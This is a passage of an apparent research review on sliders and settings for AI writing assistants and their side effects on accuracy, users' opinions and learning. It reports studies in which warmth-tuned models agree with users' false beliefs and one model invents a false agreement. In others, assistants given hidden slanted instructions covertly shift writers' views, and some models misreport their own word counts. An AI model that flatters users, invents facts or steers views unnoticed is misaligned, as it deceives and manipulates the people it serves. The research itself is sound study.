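In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (June 2026) gave 16 people, mostly academics in science and technology, a chatbot with a complexity slider. Participants asked about scientific topics they knew little about. The model wrote five versions of each answer at once, ranging from level 1, for a college student, to level 5, for a senior researcher. Moving the slider switched versions and highlighted the sentences that had changed.

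Thirteen participants valued the slider's flexibility. Seven also typed their preferred difficulty level into a prompt, four of them before they had seen the slider. That is good evidence that people already wanted what this slider offered, which is harder to show for DimSteer's.

Ten participants wanted the levels to be further apart, and six said that some neighboring levels felt much the same. Panigrahi and August then had several models from 2025 write five versions of the answer to each of 98 scientific questions. The best model increased the share of unfamiliar words at all four steps between levels for only 46% of the questions. The model from the user study did so for 13%, not far above the 6% expected if each step were a coin toss. Length rose much more reliably, so a reader who moved up a level could usually count on a longer answer but not on a more technical one.

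Spacing the levels more widely helped. When the levels ran from a child to an expert, the best model ordered the vocabulary correctly across them for 80% of the questions. Five levels may be too many when they represent readers as similar as a postdoctoral researcher and a senior one.

### How many sliders are too many?

The best evidence on the number of sliders comes from a study of images. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 people to adjust a computer-generated face until it matched a target, using between one and ten sliders. The sliders' directions came from PCA, as in DimSteer, but these sliders had no labels.

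Each added slider increased the number of actions by an estimated 19%, so people took about twice as many actions with five sliders as with one. Workload rose on every scale, from mental demand to frustration, and people's results became less accurate. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders.

That limit may be too strict for writing. Every slider in the experiment had a target position, so each one was another thing to get right, whereas a writer can ignore sliders she doesn't need. Labels should also help, and participants suggested them more often than any other improvement, but they help only if they are accurate. Users of *LatentGandr* (2026), a later tool for exploring images, found a slider harder to interpret when it changed several features at once, as DimSteer's sliders sometimes do.

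Half of the tasks in *GANSlider* had small preview faces along each slider. With the previews, people took about 17% fewer actions but were not faster or reliably more accurate, perhaps because looking at the previews took time. Text takes longer to absorb than faces, so DimSteer's previews may help people choose a slider without saving them any time.

### When to use sliders and when to use words

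| Study | Who chose the property | Could users also type instructions? | Felt control, compared with words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallavarapu and Gu (DimSteer) | The program, though users could add sliders | No | 9 people chose sliders, 7 chose words |
| Bo and colleagues | The researchers | Yes | No significant difference |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Mostly the user | Yes | 6.25 against 4.08 out of 7 |
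| Panigrahi and August | The researchers | Yes | Not rated |

Sliders work best when a draft already has the right content and the writer wants more or less of one property, typically tone or length. They make small corrections easy and help people who would recognize the right tone but can't describe it. Four participants in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' study mentioned this kind of difficulty when writing in a second language.

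Written instructions are better than sliders for changing content or structure, and for adding specific details, such as that the boiler failed on Monday or that the landlord has already received two letters. They are also quicker when a single instruction is enough. Most of these needs can arise in the same email, so it is sensible to offer both sliders and written instructions. Participants in two of the studies asked for both or used both without being asked.

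Studies with 12 to 16 people can detect an effect that is large and nearly universal, but they provide little information when users are more evenly divided. If sliders made no difference to workload, the chance that all 16 of DimSteer's users would report a lower workload is about 1 in 65,000. The 9-to-7 split on control, however, is compatible with anything from 30% to 80% of similar users feeling more in control with sliders. At least 13 of the 16 had to agree for a preference to be statistically significant. Even if 70% of all such users preferred sliders, a study of this size would find a significant preference only about one time in four.

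The studies have limits besides their small samples. Nearly all the participants were experienced AI users, and each tried the sliders in a single session, when a new control is still interesting. None of the studies ran long enough to show whether people kept adjusting the sliders or settled on one position.

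## Tests of whether models obey length and style settings

DimSteer's users were not convinced that each slider changed only the property on its label, but they saw only a few drafts. Researchers can measure a setting's effects across hundreds of requests without involving users. They check whether the model changes the requested property by the right amount and whether it changes anything else. Users can easily notice when a text is too short, but they may miss that a friendlier answer is also less accurate.

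### The settings in ChatGPT

In December 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users set its warmth, enthusiasm, emoji use, and use of headers and lists to More, Default or Less. Some users had complained about the tone of OpenAI's latest model, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. TechRadar's reviewer would have preferred sliders (*ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*).

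According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a chosen setting applies to the current chat and all new ones. Users therefore don't see the answer the default setting would have produced, whereas DimSteer's users could compare two versions of a draft.

OpenAI promises "the same capabilities" with a different "vibe". It also promises that answers will be as long and complete when users choose less warmth or enthusiasm, but it doesn't promise this when they choose more. Its own examples, which are illustrations rather than test results, show how asking for a different tone can also change the advice. In tips for a job interview, the warmer answer recommends preparing a few stories, practicing aloud and showing curiosity, while the less warm one also recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics.

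### Asking for 500 words

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested how closely 26 models kept to requested lengths between 16 and 8,192 words, in English and Chinese. Their basic measure is length deviation:

LD = (words written − words requested) / words requested

They convert the length deviation (LD), the difference from the requested length divided by that length, into a score out of 100. The score is 100 × e^(5·LD) for a text that is too short and 100 × e^(−2·LD) for one that is too long. Suppose Nora asks for a 500-word letter of complaint. If she gets 400 words, LD is −0.2 and the score is 100 × e^(−1), or about 37. If she gets 600 words, LD is +0.2 and the score is 100 × e^(−0.4), or about 67. The longer letter scores better because she can delete the extra words.

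The score also keeps overshoots and undershoots from canceling out. If Nora's target was 500 words and she got 400 one day and 600 the next, the average deviation would be zero, although both letters missed by 100 words.

When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 75 and missed the target by 13% on average, while GPT-4o missed by 31%. Models did much better when given a maximum length, with GPT-4o scoring 97, but a 100-word answer is enough to satisfy a limit of 500 words.

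Models miss length targets partly because they count their own words badly. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had models add a word count to each text, the counts were often wrong. One small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the requested number even when its text was longer or shorter.

Some newer models reliably keep to short length limits. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), models had to critique images in 50 to 150 words. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B stayed within that range every time, while three weaker models did so less than half the time.

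Long texts remain harder. *StoryScope* (2026) reports on more than 10,000 stories per model, with typical targets between 3,000 and 7,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the target by 17% on average and GPT-5.4 by 40%. GPT-5.4's stories averaged only 409 words over the target because those that were too short partly offset those that were too long.

Even among recent models, some ignore a limit that others respect. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, set a cap of 3,000 words on each brief:

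| Model | Briefs | Typical words (range) | Briefs that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 | 2,034 (1,482 to 2,668) | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 2,333 (2,146 to 2,504) | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50 | 2,811 (101 to 3,798) | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 3,654 (2,846 to 7,069) | 27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 | 5,239 (4,326 to 6,940) | 30 |

GPT-6 Astra typically wrote 7,084 words without a cap, so the cap had a large effect on it. Claude Opus 5 usually exceeded the cap, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 never did, so more capable models don't always follow length limits better.

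A model can also stop far below a limit. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), which capped answers at 1,000 words, the average length ranged from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grok 4 also covered fewer of the arguments on each topic, mainly because its answers were shorter. A length setting therefore partly determines how many of the arguments a reader sees.

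### Reading level and formality

Reading level is harder to control than length. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote passages of a given length and difficulty. They missed the requested length by 7% to 12% on average, with the help of a program that made them try again when the length was wrong. But only 21% to 32% of the passages fell within the requested difficulty range. The errors followed a regular pattern, so a program could measure each passage and instruct the model to make it easier or harder.

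Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured side effects as well. They had models rewrite texts, then used fixed formulas to score each version from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, length and variety of vocabulary. The formula for difficulty, for example, uses sentence length and syllables per word.

Suppose a teacher wants a story made harder to read, from 0.3 to 0.7, but just as informal, with formality staying at 0.3. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.5. It fell short by 0.1 of the 0.4 requested, so the miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The side-effect score divides the unwanted change by the total distance the text moved:

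0.2 / √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.55

A score of 0 means that only the requested properties changed, and a score of 1 means that all the movement was unwanted.

Larger models usually had less miscalibration, but even the best model had a median side-effect score of 0.72. When asked only to make a text harder to read, models tended to make it more formal too. They did worse on requests that went against this tendency, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. Detailed instructions, including ones not to change anything else, did not solve the problem.

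Chang and colleagues then trained a small model to reduce its total error on difficulty and formality. The error fell from 0.30 to 0.12, but the average side-effect score did not improve. Before this training, the model had sometimes copied the text unchanged, which avoided side effects but did not make the requested changes.

These models were from 2025 or earlier. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They compared answers of similar length, written with and without an instruction such as "be friendly", and had another model judge which showed more of a given quality.

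In everyday conversation, asking for friendliness made six of the eight models seem less professional. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the six, the judge found the friendly answer more professional in only 38% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. The researchers tried four ways to correct these side effects, including new instructions and further training, but these often weakened the requested style. A user who wants a friendly, professional email may therefore have to give up some of one quality to get the other.

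### What a shorter or plainer answer leaves out

A shorter answer can be less accurate, which is harder to see in the text than a change of tone. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with questions based on true and false stories in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. No such plan existed, but one model described a confidential agreement with Italy.

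Instructions to be brief made models more likely to go along with false stories. The effect was statistically significant for 11 of the 17 models, and the largest drop in performance was 20%. In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), the company behind the test suggests that a good rebuttal takes more words, so a model that must be brief either invents a short answer or seems unhelpful. That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, since a model can reject a false story in a few words, such as "no such plan exists".

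Brevity can improve accuracy. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examined problems on which large models did worse than small ones. Asking for short answers raised the large models' accuracy by 26 percentage points, apparently because long reasoning had led to errors. But the problems were unusual by design, so the result is weak evidence of how brevity affects accuracy on ordinary questions.

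A formatting rule can affect content. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), answers written without bullet points were 89% as long as ordinary answers but kept only 58% of the ordinary answers' factual claims. Two ordinary answers to the same question would also differ somewhat, so the rule may not explain the whole loss. The models were also fairly old. Still, ChatGPT users make a similar request when they choose fewer headers and lists, and they might assume that only the layout will change.

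### Warmth by training and warmth by instruction

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warmer model makes more mistakes. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false beliefs. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer without changing their meaning, and trained five models on the results. They then asked the original and warm versions factual and medical questions.

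The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to about 12 when the user expressed sadness. Nearly all the warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on such tests could sincerely promise "the same capabilities" and miss the extra errors.

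Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations. The error rates of these versions ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, which suggests that warmth rather than training in general caused the harm.

But a user who selects more warmth doesn't retrain the model. OpenAI does not explain how its setting works, but it probably adds an instruction, since it combines with the user's custom instructions. The researchers also tested this approach by putting a request for warmth in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The loss of accuracy was smaller and varied more between models and tasks, but it still reached 14 points for one model and 12 for another when users stated false beliefs.

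Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, also found that instructions had mixed effects. As they asked GPT-4o-mini for more warmth, its score on a mathematics test fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. A prompt that asked it for warmth about feelings and directness about facts avoided most of the damage. A warm prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped it reason, but halved its score on medical reasoning.

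They also dispute the explanation for the training result. When they trained models on similar conversations without making the replies warmer, performance often fell just as much, so they attribute the drop to a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

The new experiment only partly supports their objection. It shows that training can reduce accuracy without any change in tone, but not that this happened in the earlier study by Ibrahim and colleagues. Neutral training lowered the mathematics score of one model in the new experiment by 27 points and of another by 14, whereas the warm models in the earlier study kept their mathematical ability. The new experiment also used about ten times as many conversations and seems to have caused more general damage.

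The evidence on current models concerns a different instruction, to put accuracy first. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models with and without it, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The instruction reduced sycophancy in all eight but made seven more likely to withhold support that the user deserved. Instructions about how to treat users therefore still have side effects in the newest models. None of these studies tested ChatGPT's warmth setting itself, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

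### What an honest label would include

For a length setting, users need to know whether the number is a target or a maximum, and by how much the model usually misses it. "About 500 words, usually within 50" would be a useful label if tests supported it. The program could also count the words in each draft and display the total, since the model's own count is unreliable. It could display the reading level too, which a simple formula can estimate.

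No formula can check whether an answer is true, so the company would have to test each position of a tone or brevity setting before release. Standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics are not enough, because they did not detect the extra errors that warm models made on other factual and medical questions. The tests should also include misleading questions and prompts in which users state false beliefs. The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, since the same instruction can help one model and harm another.

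If the tests supported it, a label might read "Warmer: more encouraging, usually less professional, and more likely to agree with you when you are wrong". Nora could reasonably choose that setting for a thank-you note, but she would want to change it before asking whether she may legally withhold the rent.

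## Experiments on whether free choice protects what people write and think

Even an honest label describes only what a setting usually does, so the user still has to judge each suggestion. In the writing experiments below, people did not always keep their own views and style, even though they had full authority over the text. Designers often assume, however, that someone who can ignore every suggestion stays in charge of the content.

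### An assistant that took sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media was good for society, and in the other that it was bad. The program repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the model tended to go along with writers who disagreed with the view it was told to argue.

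Other people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Writers without an assistant argued in 28% of their sentences that social media was good and in 38% that it was bad. Each assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence supported the view its suggestions favored.

The writers' opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The difference in average opinion was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

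Writers who accepted text to finish quickly can't explain the whole effect on the posts. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any words from the assistant. Posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds leaned furthest toward the assistant's side, but posts by people who took four to six minutes also leaned that way.

Few writers noticed the assistant's slant or its influence on their arguments. Among those who probably agreed with the assistant already, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who probably disagreed, 30% said so, but more than half called the suggestions balanced. Only about a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

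Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds. After the task, the researchers asked people what they had believed before it, but the assistant had slightly affected even those answers, so some writers may have misremembered their earlier opinions.

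### Warnings did not help

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, reports two experiments, which Dolan describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). In the second, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved toward its side, while those of unaided writers did not change.

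The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterward. Neither step reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci had expected the warning to work because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

The first experiment tested whether opinions shifted only because people saw new arguments. Its 1,485 participants wrote about standardized testing in education. One group received automatic suggestions in favor of testing, and another read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a 5-point scale compared with writing unaided, more than the list did. About three-quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

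About 30% of the participants who were shown suggestions accepted none of the suggested words. Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too, but Williams-Ceci's own statement, that attitudes shifted "even including" such people, could mean only that the average included them. If they had not moved at all, the other participants would have had to move by about 0.7 points on average to produce the overall shift of half a point. If people's opinions shift even when they reject every suggestion, the freedom to reject suggestions doesn't protect someone who still reads them, whereas an off switch would.

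These experiments measured opinions soon after people wrote, so nobody knows whether the shift lasts or grows with repeated use. They also used deliberately biased assistants, and an ordinary assistant may influence opinions less or in no consistent direction.

### What happens at each suggestion

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined how such shifts might happen. They had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then played back each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking.

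Many of the writers described a similar sequence. When they paused to think, a suggestion appeared within a second or two, and they stopped working out their own idea to read it. One said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence". They then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort than thinking of something to say. If they accepted it, they often reworded it or added an example from their own lives, but usually kept its main idea.

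Writers could agree with a suggestion even when it led away from what they had planned to say. One had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". DimSteer's users similarly made style changes that they said they would not have thought of.

The writers nevertheless said they felt in control because they were free to reject or edit suggestions. One argued that the assistant could not have influenced the text because the writer had turned down some suggestions. Another noticed that the text had moved away from an originally neutral position, but was comfortable with this because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". Bhat and colleagues point out that the writers chose which ideas to accept but not which ideas they saw.

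Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence. Two writers who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments, so it still affected what they wrote about. A third, a trained writer, tried to type fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing, which a pause switch would have done with less effort.

Bhat and colleagues also analyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. This analysis explains the earlier result but doesn't independently confirm it, because it uses the same data. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, apparently because they spent much of the time saved reading suggestions.

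The odds that a topic appeared in the finished text were about four times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. When only words the writers typed themselves were counted, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Part of this link probably exists because the writing also influenced the suggestions. The assistant continued whatever was already on the page, so someone who mentioned loneliness was more likely to see a suggestion about loneliness.

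Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the favorable one wrote more about global connections. The assistants therefore changed what people wrote about, but it is less certain how much they changed the sentences people composed themselves.

### Suggestions that make texts more alike

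An assistant can also change people's writing without being told to take a side. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had each lived in only one country. Each person wrote in English about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and then wrote an email asking a manager for two weeks' leave. About half the participants received automatic suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

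The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the similarity of two texts as the cosine between their lists. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Texts from the same country also became more alike.

A program trained to tell which country a writer came from was right 90.6% of the time for unaided texts and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, while guessing would be right a little over half the time.

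Part of this convergence is unavoidable. Suggestions supplied about 53% of the text in the Indian participants' assisted writing and 42% in the Americans', and people who accept phrases from the same model will produce similar texts. The texts do lose variety, but this doesn't show that the writers' own style changed. Testing that would require comparing the words they typed themselves, or something they wrote later without help.

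The evidence that the Indian writers moved toward American style is weaker than the evidence that texts converged. With suggestions, Indian texts became 0.22 standard deviations more similar to unaided American texts, but American texts also became 0.12 standard deviations more similar to unaided Indian ones. The statistical tests treat every pair of texts as independent, although each text belongs to many pairs, so they overstate how certain the results from these 118 writers are. In the emails, the most common suggestions included "finds you well", so both groups may have been moving toward office English.

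The suggestions affected participants' choice of subject less than their wording. The assistant's first festival suggestion was always Christmas, yet only 5 of the 36 Indian participants with suggestions wrote about it, compared with 3 of the 24 without. For food, the first suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and sushi appeared in three of the essays Indian participants wrote with suggestions and none of those written without.

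Most Indian writers therefore kept their own subjects but often described them in more general terms. In one pair of essays about the festival of Diwali, the unaided writer described worshiping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. The assisted writer also mentioned lamps, but accepted phrases about family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth". Agarwal and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

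Across both countries, the writers accepted 12.3% of the suggestions and dismissed most of the rest within half a second by continuing to type. People can thus reject most suggestions and still end up with a text that the model wrote about half of.

### Catching errors in requested suggestions

All four studies used automatic suggestions, so none tests whether on-demand help protects writers. Mor Naaman of Cornell University is an author of all four, so results from an unconnected group would add confidence.

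In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) let writers decide when to ask for suggestions. Each of the 48 participants had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. Pressing Tab displayed up to five continuations, which writers could steer through an instruction box. The researchers had the program put a spelling or grammatical error into two of every five suggestions.

The experiment varied what people knew about how the system worked, which HCI researchers call their mental model. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the system. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, for instance that a language model generates the suggestions and the program then filters them. Rismani and colleagues expected the longer video to make people better at catching errors.

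| | How to use it | How to use it and how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions that contained an error | 15% | 23% |
| Accepted suggestions with errors, per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Ownership (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.93 |

If people had picked suggestions at random, about 40% of their choices would have contained an error. Both groups did much better than that, so they were exercising some oversight. But in a 300-word letter, people who had seen the shorter video still accepted about two faulty suggestions, and those who had seen the longer one accepted about three. Some people corrected the errors afterward, but the finished letters of the longer-video group still contained more errors, according to the grammar checker Grammarly.

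Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who understood the system better may have trusted it too much. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The difference in the share of faulty suggestions was not statistically significant, and the difference per 100 words was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for native language. Only 42% of the group that watched the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The safer conclusion is that explaining how the assistant works did not make people better at checking its output.

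Both groups reported a strong sense of control, and many participants said this was because they could choose when to ask. "I like that I have to ask it for the suggestion", one said. This is some of the most direct evidence that request buttons help people feel in control, although no group had automatic suggestions for comparison. People felt in control even though they let through errors that most of them knew to look for. A slanted argument would be harder to catch than a spelling mistake because it doesn't look wrong.

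On-demand help could protect people's views better or worse than automatic help. If suggestions change what people write by arriving before they have finished thinking, a request button should help, because the writer can finish first. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. But participants in the cover-letter study often asked for suggestions when they didn't know what to say next. A writer with no idea of her own has nothing to compare the suggestion with, so she may be especially easy to influence.

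### Why people feel in control anyway

A control may make people feel better even if it does nothing. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied settings that were supposed to change which posts appeared in a social media feed. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had such settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves.

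Later evidence suggests that such placebo effects are weaker. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect than the original study. On a related question, *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to win. People may therefore be harder to fool with a meaningless choice than designers or critics expect.

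A feed setting is difficult to check because users never see the feed they would otherwise have had. A "Creativity" slider that takes effect before the model writes has the same problem, so one that did nothing could go unnoticed for some time. But a writer who doesn't press the Tab key can see that the gray suggested words have gone. She does control the words, but she is mistaken if she concludes from this that the ideas are her own too.

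Real control can also make people more willing to rely on a machine. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and how much they could adjust them made little difference.

In that study, relying more on the algorithm improved people's results because it forecast better than they did. Opinions can't be scored for accuracy as forecasts can. If the freedom to edit also makes writers rely more on a model, they could accept more of its text, and so more of its slant, than they would from a tool that allowed no changes. The writer who said "I could take it back" reasoned similarly. None of the writing experiments tested this possibility by removing the option to edit.

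### Persuasion or unnoticed steering?

A defender of these tools could reply that people can be influenced without losing agency. People also change their minds after reading a book or talking to an editor, and nobody thinks they have lost control of their thoughts. The writer who accepted points about fake news and harassment had remembered some real problems. If Nora learns from a suggestion that tenants can sometimes withhold rent, and decides to mention this option after checking the law, she has more choices than before.

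But the slanted assistants differed from books and editors. Most people who used them thought they were balanced, while a reader usually knows who wrote a book and can pick another. Their suggestions also arrived while the writer was still deciding what to say, whereas an editor normally comments on an existing draft.

The failed warnings complicate the first difference. If people shift as much when they know about a bias as when they don't, ignorance of the bias can't be causing the shift. A defender could say the warned writers considered the arguments and found them good, while a critic could say the influence doesn't depend on conscious judgment, so knowing about it doesn't help. Even if the critic is right, a warning could still help people who can then switch the assistant off.

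The comparison with the fixed list supports the critic, since the same arguments should persuade about equally well in either form. However, people may have skimmed the list, while the suggestions came one at a time and fitted the sentence they were writing. Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the arguments persuaded people. Posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion would be expected to work gradually. This evidence is also weak, because writers could see a suggestion before finishing that sentence.

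Williams-Ceci mentions three ways in which writing could change an opinion without the writer judging an argument to be good. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, infer their views from what they have written, or find one side's points easier to remember. Further experiments could separate these possibilities from ordinary persuasion:

| Test | Expected if good arguments persuade people | Expected if suggestions steer them unnoticed |
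|---|---|---|
| Suggest strong arguments to some writers and weak ones to others | Strong arguments shift opinions more | Both shift opinions about equally |
| Have writers type out the suggested arguments, marked as somebody else's | Opinions shift about as much | Opinions shift less |
| Show writers how their opinion changed and ask whether they stand by it | Most do, and can give a reason | Many are surprised or take it back |

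The last test comes closest to what people mean by keeping their own views. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did something slightly different when they told writers about the bias afterward. A writer who is told this may not realize that her own opinion has moved unless the researchers also show her the answer she gave weeks earlier.

Adding a request button to the same experiment would show whether on-demand help protects people's views. One group of writers would receive slanted suggestions automatically, and a second only on request. The second group would probably see fewer suggestions, so a smaller shift in their views might mean only that they had read less. A third group would therefore receive as many suggestions as the second, but at times the writers had not chosen. Comparing these two groups would show whether asking itself makes a difference.

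## Experiments on learning and effort when help is available on request

A request button lets people finish a thought before they ask for help, but it also lets them avoid the work when it gets hard. This matters most to people who are trying to learn. Most of the evidence comes from chess players and students, whom researchers tested later without help.

### The chess experiment

In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani followed more than 200 chess-club members through 12 weeks of training. The players had trained for at least a year and could earn bonuses of up to $150, as Glessmer (2026) notes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*.

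The participants played training games at home against a chess program that matched their level. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, when a position contained an important opportunity, the program automatically showed a tip that there was a best move, but not which move it was. After the player moved, the program either confirmed the choice or revealed and explained the better move. Half of the players also had a button that showed the best move at any time, with the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

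After 12 weeks, players without the button had improved by 64% and players with it by 30%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an account by one of the researchers. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the gap remained when the team retested the players some weeks later.

Both groups in this experiment received automatic tips, and one also had a button for requesting help. No group had the button alone, so the experiment tests the effect of adding it to automatic tips and does not compare automatic with on-demand help. It is easy to mistake for that comparison. PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help*, for example, describes one group that received guidance from the system and another that could request help whenever it chose.

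Another difference is that the button solved the problem, while the tips only pointed it out. A button that gave only a hint might have done much less harm.

Players with the button requested help about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the last, or once every three or four moves. They knew this was bad for them. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on".

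#### Why players with the button learned less

One explanation the researchers propose is that the button replaced the struggle through which people learn. Players who had it did better in their training games at first, but the others eventually caught up without it. The harm came from requests in positions that were hard for the player but within reach, while requests in very easy or far too difficult positions made little difference. Because players chose when to click, this finding about difficulty is less secure than the comparison between the two groups.

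The other explanation is that players with the button practiced less. They completed 24% fewer training games, and many said in a survey that using the button made training feel less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing fewer would have reduced it from 64% to about 49%. Lost practice could then account for a little under half of the gap, so players must also have learned less from each game.

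The button reduced learning less for more motivated players, measured by the hours a week they had spent on chess before the study, but even they learned less with it than without it. Skill gave no protection, since strong players relied on the button too much, just as beginners did.

Hamsa Bastani compares the button to a jar of cookies in a kitchen cabinet. Fudenberg and Levine's model describes this kind of temptation, and some players may have wanted to be rid of it. When the researchers asked players with the button what training they would choose in future, 40% chose "no tips", the most popular answer. Glessmer reads this as a wish not to be tempted. But some players may have disliked the automatic tips, which this choice would presumably also have removed.

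People can also ask for help at the wrong times even when they aren't tempted by an easy answer. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform. The players were far more likely to seek AI feedback after a success than after a failure, even though feedback on failures improved their later play and feedback on successes made it worse.

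### Physics students with full or shared control

*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of on-demand help at a high school in southwest China. The researchers randomly assigned 373 students to three groups for five weeks. The school banned smart devices in classrooms, so students marked difficult physics problems on paper, teachers scanned the sheets, and AI feedback arrived the next day.

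Students in one group had full control and had to say whether they wanted a hint, an explanation or more practice problems. Students in the second group only identified the problem, and the system chose the feedback. The third group had no AI help.

Neither kind of help changed exam scores on average. The third of students with the best earlier grades improved by 0.38 standard deviations with full control, which was statistically significant, and by 0.31 with shared control, which was not. These two results are too close to tell apart with only about 30 top students in each group, though Dai and colleagues conclude that shared control worked less well.

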